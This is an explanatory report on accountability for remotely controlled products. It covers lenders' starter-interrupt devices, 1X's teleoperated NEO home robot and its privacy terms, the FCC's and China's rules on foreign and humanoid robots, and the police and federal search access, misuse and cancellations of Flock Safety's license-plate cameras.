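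A product liability claim requires a defect in the design, manufacturing or warnings. A starter-interrupt device that stops a car on command is working as its maker intended, and the customer probably received a warning. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, and courts have said little about what a company owes the users of its connected devices after the sale. Even if the injured driver overcomes these obstacles, the lender can argue that the other vehicle caused the injury. Crootof thinks this shifts the blame to whoever was nearest, much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

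The legal barriers Crootof describes are plausible, but the argument rests on how judges are likely to reason, not on a count of failed lawsuits. Some judges might readily see that disabling a car in traffic is dangerous. Farmers also found another route against Deere by arguing that the company had harmed competition. Competition law helped them because Deere's restrictions raised the price of repairs, but it would be little use to someone stranded by a lender in a competitive market.

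### New duties for remote control

Crootof's *Accountability for the Internet of Torts* proposes that courts could recognize a "service defect" when a company causes harm by the way it withdraws or alters a service, and could refuse to enforce overly invasive contract terms. Courts could also relax the rules on causation by weighing how foreseeable and serious the harm was, so that a lender could not escape liability just because another car directly caused the injury. Or the law could require companies to go through a public authority before disabling a device, as some physical repossessions already require.

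The most ambitious proposal would make these companies fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interests of the person relying on them. A company would owe its customers a duty of care, which would bar it from disabling a device when harm was foreseeable. It would also owe them a duty of loyalty, which would bar it from using a device's data to catch customers breaking their contracts. The duty of care fits a pacemaker or a car well, but the duty of loyalty fits a lender poorly, because a lender's interests openly conflict with the borrower's once a payment is late.

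Crootof accepts that remote control has benefits. In 2018 Consumer Reports found that Tesla's Model 3 took longer to stop than comparable cars, and Tesla sent out an update that shortened its stopping distance by 19 feet. Remote locks can also stop thieves from using what they steal. CNN reported in 2022 that Russian troops had stolen farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, but could not use it because it had been locked remotely. Starter-interrupt devices can help people with poor credit get a car at all, and they avoid physical repossessions, which sometimes turn violent.

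Most of these benefits don't require a company to act against the owner's wishes. An owner will usually welcome better brakes, and can ask for a lock when thieves take the tractor. Credit is the difficult case, because the lender offers the loan on the understanding that it can disable the car if the borrower stops paying. Banning the devices might leave some people without a car, though Crootof says only that companies "may" pass on their savings. It would be better to regulate how lenders use them. Rules could require lenders to give several days' notice, allow emergency trips and never disable a running car. Lenders could still collect their debts, and the parents who needed to reach an emergency room would have been protected.

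## Home humanoids with remote operators

A home humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape that does housework. If its maker's staff can look through its cameras and move its arms, the maker has more control over it than a lender has over a borrower's car through a starter-interrupt device, which can stop the car but not drive it. The main example is NEO, which the American company 1X opened for pre-orders in October 2025. NEO is 168 centimeters tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription.

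### What NEO does alone and what a person does for it

1X intends NEO to work autonomously by default. An AI model called Redwood controls its walking and its hands together, and the owner assigns chores by voice or through an app. In 1X's videos, NEO waters a plant, puts away dishes and carries a cup to the kitchen. But according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic tasks alone, and cooking will be blocked entirely. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reported that Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, has also ruled out picking up anything hot, sharp or too heavy.

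If NEO hasn't learned a chore, the owner can book a session with an "Expert", a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and controls its body. This is teleoperation, whereas Waymo's cars get remote assistance.

An Expert can connect only after the owner schedules a session and lets them in by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change color while a person is in control. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark rooms as off limits. Blurring people still leaves other private things visible, such as letters on the kitchen table, and NEO cannot clean a room that is off limits.

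Owners therefore have much more say than the borrowers whose lenders disabled their cars. But 1X writes and runs the software behind these controls, and owners cannot check from home whether the blurring works on the operator's end. Responsibility is easier to trace during a remote session than during autonomous work because one known person is moving the robot. That person is also the easiest to blame if a vase breaks, even if the problem was a poor camera angle or a slow connection.

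In October 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* spent a day with 1X's robot NEO at the company's headquarters, and the robot completed no tasks on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. With a person in a headset controlling it, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it almost fell over while closing the dishwasher. Better AI alone might not fix these problems, since they occurred while a person was controlling the robot.

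The Jerusalem Post reported that Børnich admitted remote operators would do most of the work at first. He later said NEO would handle most tasks by itself during 2026, though not very well to begin with. A product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at roughly 60% to 70%, but gives no source and doesn't say whether this is a share of chores or of time, so the figure isn't much use.

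1X announced a newer system, the 1X World Model, in January 2026. Given an instruction, it generates a short video of how the task should look and then converts the video into movements. The company's demonstrations show NEO ironing a shirt and scrubbing a plate, but 1X chose them, so they probably make the robot look more capable than it is. The system still has trouble with pouring, and it needs twelve seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement.

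1X started production in Hayward, California, at the end of April 2026 and gave its own employees priority for the first robots. Contrary Research's *1X* describes initial consumer deployments as under way, while SMARTmania reported in November that some American customers should get theirs before the end of the year. Either way, there is very little independent evidence of how NEO performs in the homes of people who do not work for 1X.

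### What customers agree to

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) cover the $200 deposit and a place on the waiting list. Customers may use the robot only at home and may not resell it. 1X can cancel any pre-order for any reason if it refunds the deposit. It also caps its total liability, including for negligence, at the amount of the deposit, as far as the law allows. The cap may matter little, because the sale itself comes under a separate contract, the Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at purchase.

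Customers who pre-order also confirm that they have read and consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025). The policy covers information from the company's website "and other interactions", such as contact details, payments and browsing activity. It does not mention video, sound or floor plans recorded by a robot. It lets 1X send personal information abroad, sell or transfer it in a merger or bankruptcy, and give it to the police or other authorities when the company believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate. It is unclear whether these rules would apply to a robot's recordings of someone's home.

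1X makes its promises about robot data elsewhere, in an FAQ. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as saying that it uses data from household tasks to improve NEO, does not sell the data or use it to build customer profiles, and lets customers opt out. Even if they opt out, NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to finish a task on its own. SMARTmania reports that the company does not intend to store this data.

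1X can change the promises on its website more easily than it could change a signed contract. American regulators can pursue a company that breaks its published promises, but only if someone notices. A guest who walks past the robot has not agreed to anything, and according to a Mondaq article, state privacy laws probably did not anticipate a machine that records continuously inside a home.

An earlier case shows how recordings can leak even when the people in them have consented. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes to train its AI. Contract workers in Venezuela labeled the objects in the pictures, and some shared images, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. iRobot and the labeling contractor both called this a breach of their agreements, which was presumably true but did not undo the woman's loss of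 privacy.

Subscribers must commit to at least six months, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. 1X's pre-order documents leave the subscription's details to the point of purchase, and do not specify what the company can switch off if a subscriber stops paying, or whether it can end Expert sessions or change what the robot does. Someone who pays $20,000 needs no subscription and gets a three-year warranty, but still relies on 1X for updates, Experts and servers. If 1X withdrew those services, the robot could do, at best, the chores it had already learned. This would be remote interference in Crootof's sense.

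1X expects to need fewer Experts as NEO improves, but it also has a reason to keep some, since The Robot Report suggests that teleoperation could bring in recurring revenue. The same article reports that Kyle Vogt, formerly of Cruise and now building a home robot at The Bot Company, thinks people sometimes accept a loss of privacy more readily than expected, citing Airbnb and Uber. He may be right about customers, but the comparison is weaker for children and visitors, who did not choose the product.

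### Cheaper rivals and the limits of all of them

The Chinese company Unitree sells a small humanoid, the R1, for $4,900, about a quarter of NEO's price. The R1 isn't fully autonomous either. Unitree tells customers that most tasks will require teleoperation to train the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The American company Figure AI began testing its third humanoid in selected homes in late 2025. The robot's hands can detect a force as small as three grams, but it is still far from being a product that any household can rely on.

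Robots' hands have improved faster than their judgment. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that NEO's hands, which can sense touch and control force, still need reliable autonomy before the robot can handle everyday chores. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that does the right thing 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Some would be harmless, like dropping a sock, but the robot could also drop a pan on a toddler. They quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Three years earlier he would have guessed that it would not happen in his lifetime, so his estimate could easily change again.

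Robots are also a cost-effective substitute for people in only 0.3% of job tasks, according to a 2026 estimate by Anthropic, the AI company, cited by McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) in *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response*. The estimate covers paid work, so it is only indirect evidence about housework. But a home is harder for a robot than a warehouse because every home has a different layout and people keep moving things around.

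### Whether the biggest fleet wins

The same variety makes home recordings valuable. Each Expert session improves the AI model that runs every NEO, so an operator who teaches a robot in Ohio to load an awkward dishwasher may also help a robot in Texas. Børnich describes this as a kind of social contract, in which early buyers provide data from their homes and 1X uses it to improve the product. If this works as he hopes, the company with the largest fleet will keep extending its lead.

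Having robots in homes may not give a company a decisive data advantage. 1X's World Model draws on a vast number of internet videos, which other companies can also use. A competitor with no robots in homes can pay people to record themselves doing chores. Open models and cheap machines would help small firms too.

The companies with the largest fleets may not have the right data for housework. AgiBot made 30.4% of the world's humanoids in 2025 and Unitree 26.4%, according to Inc. Russia. It also cites a Counterpoint Research forecast that 72% of humanoids in use by 2027 will be in logistics, manufacturing and carmaking, where robots learn little about household tasks such as laundry. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, while 1X's factory can make up to 10,000 a year at first, so 1X would be far behind if only fleet size mattered.

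Nobody outside the companies knows how much an extra thousand homes improves a model, how soon the gains shrink, or how well recordings made with one robot's body transfer to another. It is also unknown how many owners will opt out. Production is already fairly concentrated in two firms, but there is no evidence yet that data from homes caused this. It is therefore plausible but unproven that pooled data favors the largest fleet of home robots.

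A cheap robot can still leave its owner dependent on the manufacturer. If a $4,900 robot relies on the manufacturer's cloud service and updates, the manufacturer still controls it. Open models would give owners more independence than low prices do, if owners or local firms could run and modify the models without the manufacturer's help.

### The people who are filmed

In May 2026 a news photographer took pictures of factory workers in Tamil Nadu, India, wearing GoPro cameras on their heads to record their actions. Training robots requires footage like this because the internet has plenty of text about tasks such as folding a shirt but much less first-person video of them. McCullough and colleagues describe a growing business supplying this footage, including the data company Scale AI, several startups and Figure AI itself. DoorDash pays its delivery workers to submit videos of tasks. Some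 companies also collect data with gloves or with headsets that record brain waves.

Collectors have reportedly filmed garment, construction and waste workers in India, as well as barbers, plumbers and nail technicians in the United States. Some startups clean homes for free in exchange for video of the cleaner at work, which may help train the cleaner's replacement.

Pay can start out attractive but often falls as more people sign up. McCullough and colleagues argue for stronger labor laws and chose cases that support that argument, though they draw on reporting by several news organizations. Their prediction of displacement also fits poorly with the 0.3% figure they cite. For now, the recordings are a much more immediate issue for these workers than the robots are.

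Ownership of the footage depends on contracts whose terms are mostly not public. The company that trains a model normally controls it. Someone who sells a recording of their ironing has no obvious claim on the robots trained with it, and cannot easily remove its influence once a model has learned from it. In an opinion article in Mint, three writers object to Indian homemakers being paid to film their chores for an industry whose intellectual property and profits are mostly outside India. NEO's owners can refuse to share data and still keep the robot, whereas workers who refuse to wear the camera lose the pay.

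### The American action on foreign robots

Companies need authorization from the U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they can import or sell equipment such as wireless robots. On July 28, 2026, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which bars new models from getting that authorization. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), the agency acted on a finding by national security agencies that such robots could let hostile actors spy on Americans or take control of the machines.

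The action is in force, but it is narrower than a ban on foreign robots. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) sets out the limits:

| Situation | Effect of the FCC's action |
|---|---|
| Robot already in someone's home | None |
| Model the FCC authorized earlier | Still on sale |
| New foreign-produced model | No authorization without Conditional Approval from the Department of War |
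| Security and compatibility updates | Allowed until at least January 1, 2029 |
| Purchases by federal agencies | Not affected by this action |

Manufacturers have until January 1, 2028 to apply for Conditional Approval. The definition of advanced robotic devices covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, sense their surroundings and have a network connection above a modest speed. It excludes cars, drones, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that it includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers.

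The security concerns have some basis. In early 2026 a researcher found a way into the camera feeds, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots. Other researchers showed that Bluetooth flaws let them take over several Unitree models, and that the attack could spread to other robots nearby. A separate flaw could have given anyone with the right digital key full remote control of Unitree's older Go1 robot dog. These security failures are not evidence that the Chinese government used the robots to spy.

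The definition names no country, though lawyers widely understand China to be the target, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). It covers any robot that does not qualify as a domestic product under the federal Buy American standard, whoever owns the manufacturer, so it includes robots that American companies build abroad. Assembling a new version of NEO in Hayward would not by itself make it a domestic product, because that also depends on where its components come from.

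The rule protects Americans from some insecure or hostile foreign suppliers, but it doesn't protect owners from domestic suppliers, which can keep the same cameras, update channel and remote staff. It could also reduce competition from cheap machines made abroad, which is the best check on concentration in this market. Unitree can keep selling models the FCC has already authorized, but it would need the Pentagon's approval to release a new one. Existing models may also suffer, because the exemption for updates covers security patches and compatibility with operating systems, and may not cover an update that teaches a robot a new chore.

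The FCC action also gives the government more control over the market. The Department of War now decides which foreign robots are safe enough to sell to households, an unusual role for a military department. The action may be justified on security grounds, but it shelters domestic companies without requiring anything in return, such as independent security tests or a right for owners to refuse remote access.

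### China's proposed rules

On December 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots. According to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), the ministry published a plan to develop nine standards, allowed 18 months for each, and took comments from December 3 to 9. Mediafax's *China vrea să împiedice oamenii să se îndrăgostească de roboții umanoizi* reported that the other eight standards include electrical and mechanical safety. The plan does not bind manufacturers yet, and the ethics standard is at an earlier stage than the "draft rules" some news reports described.

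Most headlines were about romance. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots and could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand and could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. In June the Chinese company UBTech unveiled humanoid companions with silicone skin, with premium versions priced at around $137,000, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026). The ministry also wants companies not to put basic companionship behind a paywall, which would remove one way to exploit lonely customers who might pay whatever it cost to keep the robot talking.

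The privacy provisions matter more for a robot like NEO. *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times based on Xinhua reporting, says companies would need informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and encrypted storage for biometric data. They would also have to delete data within set time limits and erase everything on a robot when it is scrapped. 1X's privacy policy sets no fixed period for keeping data. If China adopts and enforces these provisions, customers there would have firmer rights against the manufacturer than the FCC's action gives Americans.

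The weak points are enforcement and who writes the rules. HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reported that, according to the ministry, Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft the rules. It is sensible to consult manufacturers because they know how the machines work, but these three have an interest in keeping access to customers' data. The proposal as reported would leave the manufacturer in charge of the model and its updates.

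Each robot would also carry a unique identifier that nobody could alter. After an accident, this would help investigators trace the robot to its manufacturer and operator, whose responsibilities the standard would define. It could also help the authorities track who has which robot. Xinhua's summary of the privacy provisions includes restrictions on companies but no limit on the state's access.

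## Flock Safety's license-plate cameras and police access

American police can already search the recordings of a large private camera network. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, leases license-plate readers to police departments, towns, shops and homeowners' associations. Officers act on what the cameras record. In one case, according to Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce*, a camera misread an "O" on a plate as a zero, and police held a couple at gunpoint in front of their three-year-old granddaughter.

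### How one town's camera joins a national search

A Flock camera usually sits on a roadside pole with a solar panel and photographs every vehicle that passes. Software reads the plate and describes the vehicle, including its make, color and marks such as a roof rack or bumper sticker. Flock keeps these records, with the time and place, in a central database. An officer with only a witness's description can search for a green pickup with a broken window. The software can also send an alert when a wanted car passes, flag repeat visitors to an area, and identify vehicles that often appear near each other.

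Each customer decides who else can search its cameras. A police department can keep the data to itself, share it with agencies it names, or open it to every agency in the state, within a set distance, or across the country. A department turns on the nationwide option, National Lookup, by checking one box, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). Agencies that turn it on can search one another's cameras. Businesses can also open their cameras to police, though Flock says businesses cannot search police cameras. Police in Yakima, Washington, had access to cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some in other states.

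Flock calls each customer's cameras a network. The police department in Renton, near Seattle, listed 91 organizations that shared their networks with it, but its officers ran searches across as many as 6,511 networks. Since June 2025, an outside agency has needed an exact plate match to get images through a nationwide search, according to *Ferndale police sever partnership with Flock Safety cameras* (Koury, 2025). This stops officers from searching distant towns' cameras by a car's color or model, but they can still track a car if they know its plate.

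This sharing gives Flock an advantage over its rivals. A department that joins gets access to thousands of other customers' cameras, and each new customer makes the subscription more useful to the rest. Pooled data can therefore favor the largest company even if that company doesn't improve its software.

Flock gives each customer two monthly audit logs, one of searches by the customer's own officers and one of searches of the customer's cameras by outsiders. Each entry gives the user, the user's agency, the date, the plate or vehicle searched for, the number of networks searched, any case number and a reason typed by the officer. The logs do not include the results, so a police chief can learn that a deputy three states away looked up a local car, but not what the deputy found or did with it.

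### How many cameras there are

Flock does not publish a list of its cameras, and the available counts differ by more than a factor of four. Most of the counts below come from Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026). The count that covers all makes of camera comes from Lerer's *A Defense Attorney Playbook For Challenging Flock Evidence* (2026).

| Who counted | Cameras | What the number covers |
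|---|---|---|
| Agencies with public transparency pages | 39,465 | Cameras of 1,517 agencies that chose to publish |
| OpenStreetMap volunteers | About 110,000 | Flock plate readers that volunteers have mapped |
| Flock, August 2026 | More than 120,000 | Cameras in about 6,000 communities |
| Reports cited by Lerer | Close to 150,000 | Plate readers of all makes |
| A private researcher's list | Up to 175,000 | Flock cameras nationwide |

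The lowest number leaves out private customers and agencies that do not publish transparency pages. In Florida, those pages account for only 6% of the cameras that volunteers have mapped. The map has errors in both directions, because nobody verifies the sightings and some traffic cameras look like Flock's. Flock readers make up about 80% of the plate readers on the map, which implies a total of roughly 137,000, close to Lerer's number.

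Flock's own figure and the volunteers' map also roughly agree, so 110,000 to 120,000 is the most credible range for late 2026. It is unclear why the private list is so much longer. The unsourced figure of more than 300,000 in Tom's Hardware's *Police Chief physically unplugs Flock cameras after the company ignores contract cancellation* is probably wrong. A public register of sensors, like the one planners proposed for Sidewalk Toronto, would make this guesswork unnecessary.

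### Three routes for immigration searches

Washington state bars its police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement. To find out whether federal agents were getting plate data anyway, the University of Washington researchers sent public records requests in July 2025 to 48 agencies that used Flock. They received records from 35 and compared the agencies' sharing settings with the logs of who had searched their camera data.

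Direct sharing has been called the "front door". At some point in 2025, at least eight agencies added the U.S. Border Patrol to the list of organizations that could search their cameras.

The "back door" was access that a department had not explicitly authorized. Ten other police departments did not have the Border Patrol on their sharing lists, but their logs contained Border Patrol searches. Between May and August 2025, dozens of Border Patrol users ran thousands of searches that covered Washington cameras. Some typed "immigration" as the reason, and others typed only "investigation" or "targeting".

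A "side door" search is one that a local officer runs for a federal agency. In May 2025 a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE", the federal deportation agency. Police elsewhere ran thousands of similar searches that included Washington cameras. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* had already reported more than 4,000 such lookups around the country, all found in the logs of one town, Danville, Illinois. They appeared there because each nationwide search leaves an entry in the log of every town it covers.

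The study is good evidence that federal agents had access, but weaker evidence of how they used it. The reason typed for a search does not establish that it led to a deportation, and ICE and the Border Patrol also investigate crimes. The researchers also could not determine how the Border Patrol got back-door access. In August 2025 Flock admitted to a previously undisclosed pilot program with the Border Patrol's parent agency, but some departments may have let the Border Patrol in by ticking the National Lookup box.

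Only three agencies' logs showed no sign of back-door or side-door searches. The researchers attribute this to the agencies sharing data only within Washington, but their own appendix lists out-of-state sharing for one of the three. Five cities refused to release their logs of outside searches, arguing that the logs were not public records because staff had never reviewed them. A sixth, Sedro-Woolley, had never run the reports.

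In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock Safety said that every customer has "complete control" over sharing and that it never shares data without the customer's knowledge. In Ferndale, Michigan, however, National Lookup was on when it should not have been, and a police captain told Koury that, as he understood it, the department had not known. Flock could be right that somebody ticked a box, but a customer who does not understand a setting has little real control over it.

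Flock has since removed federal agencies from its statewide and nationwide lookups. It also added filters that block searches when the typed reason mentions immigration or abortion and state law forbids the search. The first change should prevent much of the back-door federal access. The filters are easier to get around, because an officer searching on ICE's behalf can type "investigation" as the reason.

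### What officers type as a reason

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, analyzed the reasons police gave for millions of searches of Flock's system. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district, more than half of all their searches. Some covered over 5,800 camera networks. Police in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten searches across 6,306 networks and gave the reason as "EMPLOYMENT". Officers at 26 agencies used the system for noise complaints.

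EFF campaigns against these cameras and chose the most striking entries, but officers wrote them. Buford's school district defended its searches as a way to catch residency fraud, so these officers were probably not breaking their departments' rules. The problem is the rules themselves, which let a school check a family's address by searching cameras across the country. Such a search could also show where the family worships or sees a doctor.

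The reason an officer types can also make a search look less legitimate than it was. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged a search as "Employment Background". Their chief told EFF that the wording was poor, and that the officer was looking into a possible breach of a protective order that had come up during a background check.

In May 2025 an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock camera networks across the country for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The officer's reason, recorded in the search log of Prosser, Washington, where abortion is legal, was "had an abortion, search for female". Texas authorities considered charging her. Flock says it knows of no credible case of anyone using its technology to prosecute a woman over reproductive healthcare, which may be true, since considering a charge is not a prosecution. People in Washington learned the purpose of the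 search only because the officer stated it openly.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

*The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 *The Washington Post* had found more than 50 cases in which officers used plate databases without authorization, often to spy on wives, girlfriends and exes. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues over this kind of surveillance, counts at least 20 cases of romantic stalking. Its broader list of nearly 300 cases also includes police errors and the monitoring of protests, so these totals measure different things.

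A police officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 counts of misusing public information for allegedly tracking 11 people over more than a year, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott blocks state agencies from spending money on Flock cameras* (2026). In San Jose, California, police officials said an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been.

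Most of the stalking cases on the institute's list came to light because a victim complained, and the institute's lawyer Michael Soyfer calls them "the tip of the iceberg". There are likely more, since few people would know that an officer had searched for their car, but the number is unknown.

Flock's newer audit tool flags searches that look unusual for a department, and Flock acknowledges that reviews using it have been associated with several arrests. In Atlanta, an audit of 115,578 police searches flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further review, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026). This figure doesn't measure misuse, because flagged searches may be legitimate and the tool can miss improper ones. For example, it might never flag an officer who looked up an ex once a week under a plausible reason. Flock now plans to require a case code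 with searches, which is an improvement because a supervisor can check the code against an actual case.

### Who can be held responsible for a search

| Who | What they control | Who can impose consequences | Where accountability breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | The search and the typed reason | Police chief, prosecutors | A vague reason can hide the purpose |
| Police department | User accounts, sharing settings, audits | Town council, state | Staff may not know the settings or read the logs |
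| Town | The contract and the budget | Voters | It has no say over other towns' cameras |
| Flock | Software, default settings, cameras | Customers, courts, lawmakers | Customers see only the logs Flock gives them |
| Federal agency | Its own searches and its requests to local police | Courts, Congress | It needs no contract if a local officer searches for it |

In the other cases in this report, it was hard to identify who made a decision. Here the log records who ran each search, so an investigator who suspects an officer can look up that officer's searches. It does not record who allowed thousands of outside agencies to search the town's cameras, or who at Flock made that choice a single checkbox. Dismissing an officer who used the cameras to stalk someone is clearly right, but it leaves both of those decisions in place.

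The Texas case suggests that a large agency may know little about its own settings. In July 2026 the state police said that only agencies with signed agreements could use their Flock data, and 206 Texas agencies had one. The Texas Tribune then examined the searches made in June and reported in *After Abbott's order limiting Flock cameras* (KERA News, 2026) that 3,075 agencies had searched the state's cameras about 615,000 times that month, or once every four seconds. Almost half of those searches came from outside Texas, and more than 58,000 were for traffic infractions. When the Tribune asked about this, the state police said that agencies without agreements had been able to look up only full plate numbers and would now lose that access too.

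Flock's own staff have also used customers' cameras. Jason Hunyar, a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, found through a records request that Flock salespeople had viewed private cameras at a Jewish community center while demonstrating the system to potential customers. These included cameras at the pool and in the area where children practice gymnastics. Flock apologized, and Dunwoody's new contract stops it from using the city for demonstrations. The city already had a contract and a police department to oversee it, but a resident with time to file records requests discovered the viewing.

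### What the cameras do for police

Police leaders say the cameras help them find missing people, stolen cars and suspects. Ferndale's police credited theirs with helping in shooting and homicide investigations, and Plymouth, Minnesota, pointed to two arrests in 2026. FOX 9's *Flock camera backlash* reports that a council member in Stillwater, Minnesota, said the cameras had helped solve a fraud case and had cleared someone accused of assault. Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025.

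Searchable records of where cars have been very likely help police solve some crimes. It is much less clear how many of those crimes police would not have solved otherwise, and a count of investigations that the cameras "helped" does not measure this. Dunwoody's mayor says the cameras reduced the city's crime rate, but crime also fell in much of the country over the same years. In Wyoming, a small Minnesota town with four cameras, a council member who opposed renewing the contract said they had produced only two leads in a year.

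Research is divided on whether plate readers do much to solve or prevent crime. The University of Washington report cites three outside studies that cast doubt on this, and an analysis by Flock representatives that found the readers very effective. A company's study of its own product deserves caution, as does a campaigner's choice of studies. The best test would be for a state to install cameras in some towns, chosen at random, before buying thousands more.

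Flock says its cameras read about 20 billion plates a month with 93% accuracy, FOX 9 reported. If that means 7% of readings are wrong, the cameras misread about 1.4 billion plates a month. Nearly all of these misreadings would match no wanted vehicle and do no harm, but the few that do match can lead to an armed stop.

### The 2026 cancellations

Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes mass surveillance, counted 90 cities and counties that dropped Flock in August 2026, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). By December the group's total for the year was around 300, including governments that had declined to renew their contracts.

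Flock said in August that new city contracts were outpacing nonrenewals by about ten to one, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Secure Justice had counted 165 cancellations by late August, so a ten-to-one ratio would mean about 1,650 new customers. Yet Flock claimed more than 6,000 communities in October 2025 and still about 6,000 in August 2026. The ratio may leave out cities that ended a contract early. In December Flock cut 28% of its staff, citing slower growth, and its layoff notice in Georgia listed 391 people, according to Police1's *Flock cuts 28% of its workforce, plans new safeguards against misuse*.

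The backlash is bipartisan. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, ordered the cameras off state highways in August, according to UA.News' *Flock to cut 28% of staff amid surveillance criticism in the US*. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to stop paying for them. A state board had spent at least $30 million on more than 3,200 Flock cameras, funded by a one-dollar charge on car insurance policies. The legislature created the charge in 2023 to fight catalytic converter theft, and lawmakers told the Tribune they had never discussed plate readers. Abbott gave the order while the Tribune was preparing to publish its reporting.

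Abbott's order is limited in scope. The state police paused new installations but kept using their existing cameras, of which they had installed at least 940. Abbott's spokesman said that most outside funding for cities' cameras comes from the federal government. Republicans in Congress have since introduced the Flock-Off Act, which would end federal funding for cities and police departments that use the cameras to monitor law-abiding people.

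Canceling a Flock contract does not always reduce surveillance, since police may switch to another supplier, as Ferndale's planned to do. Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, warns that replacing Flock with a competitor may solve none of the privacy problems. Switching removes a town's cameras from the largest network, but another company could build a similar one.

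### Plymouth unplugs its cameras

Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis, had more than a dozen Flock cameras. Earlier in 2026, one of them flagged a car as stolen, and police surrounded Joel Feder, a car reviewer for The Drive, who was traveling with his family. Someone in California had entered a plate incorrectly in a national database. Flock said an alert should be only one part of an investigation, according to CBS News' *Plymouth City Council votes to terminate contract with Flock*. This advice is sensible, but it puts all the blame on the officers, who were responding to a report that the system had presented as true.

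On September 22 the council voted to end the contract, with only the mayor opposed. The police chief, Eric Fadden, suspended his department's accounts the next morning and notified Flock. He could stop his own officers from searching, but the cameras were still mounted and powered. After more than a week without a reply from Flock's head office or lawyers, he had his staff disconnect the power cords.

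Flock then sent a contractor to replace one of the unplugged cameras, The Drive reported, according to AutoSpies' *Why?*. Nearby Dayton had told Flock to do no work while the city's program was on hold, but the city found that a camera was back in service. At Elgin Community College in Illinois, someone repeatedly removed the bags that staff had put over the cameras, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*. Jalopnik presumes Flock's contractors removed them.

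This may have been a bureaucratic mistake rather than defiance, since a maintenance team could easily take an unplugged camera for a broken one. Either way, the company's repairs went ahead despite a decision by elected officials. Flock owns the cameras and its customers only subscribe, so a town that wants them gone depends on Flock to remove them. A simple contract clause could solve this by requiring Flock to switch off every camera within a day of cancellation and pay a penalty for each day it is late. Plymouth could at least turn the cameras off itself, whereas people in Chinese cities have no council that could overrule the police.

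### Warrants

In October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled that police needed a warrant to search a driver's stored plate records. A Tulsa County deputy had followed a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. He searched Flock and another system, which gave him more than 50 sightings across several states over about a month. He later stopped the car for a traffic violation, and a search turned up 91 pounds of methamphetamine. Hill barred prosecutors from using the evidence.

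Courts have usually held that nobody can expect privacy for a car on a public road. Hill reasoned that seeing a car once is different from compiling a month of its movements, and relied on a recent Supreme Court decision about phone location records. *Flock Around and Find Out* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, notes that nearly every earlier court had ruled the other way and that Hill's decision binds no one outside the case. Flock expects an appeal. Hill also found that the deputy had unlawfully prolonged the stop, so a higher court could uphold her order without ruling on the cameras.

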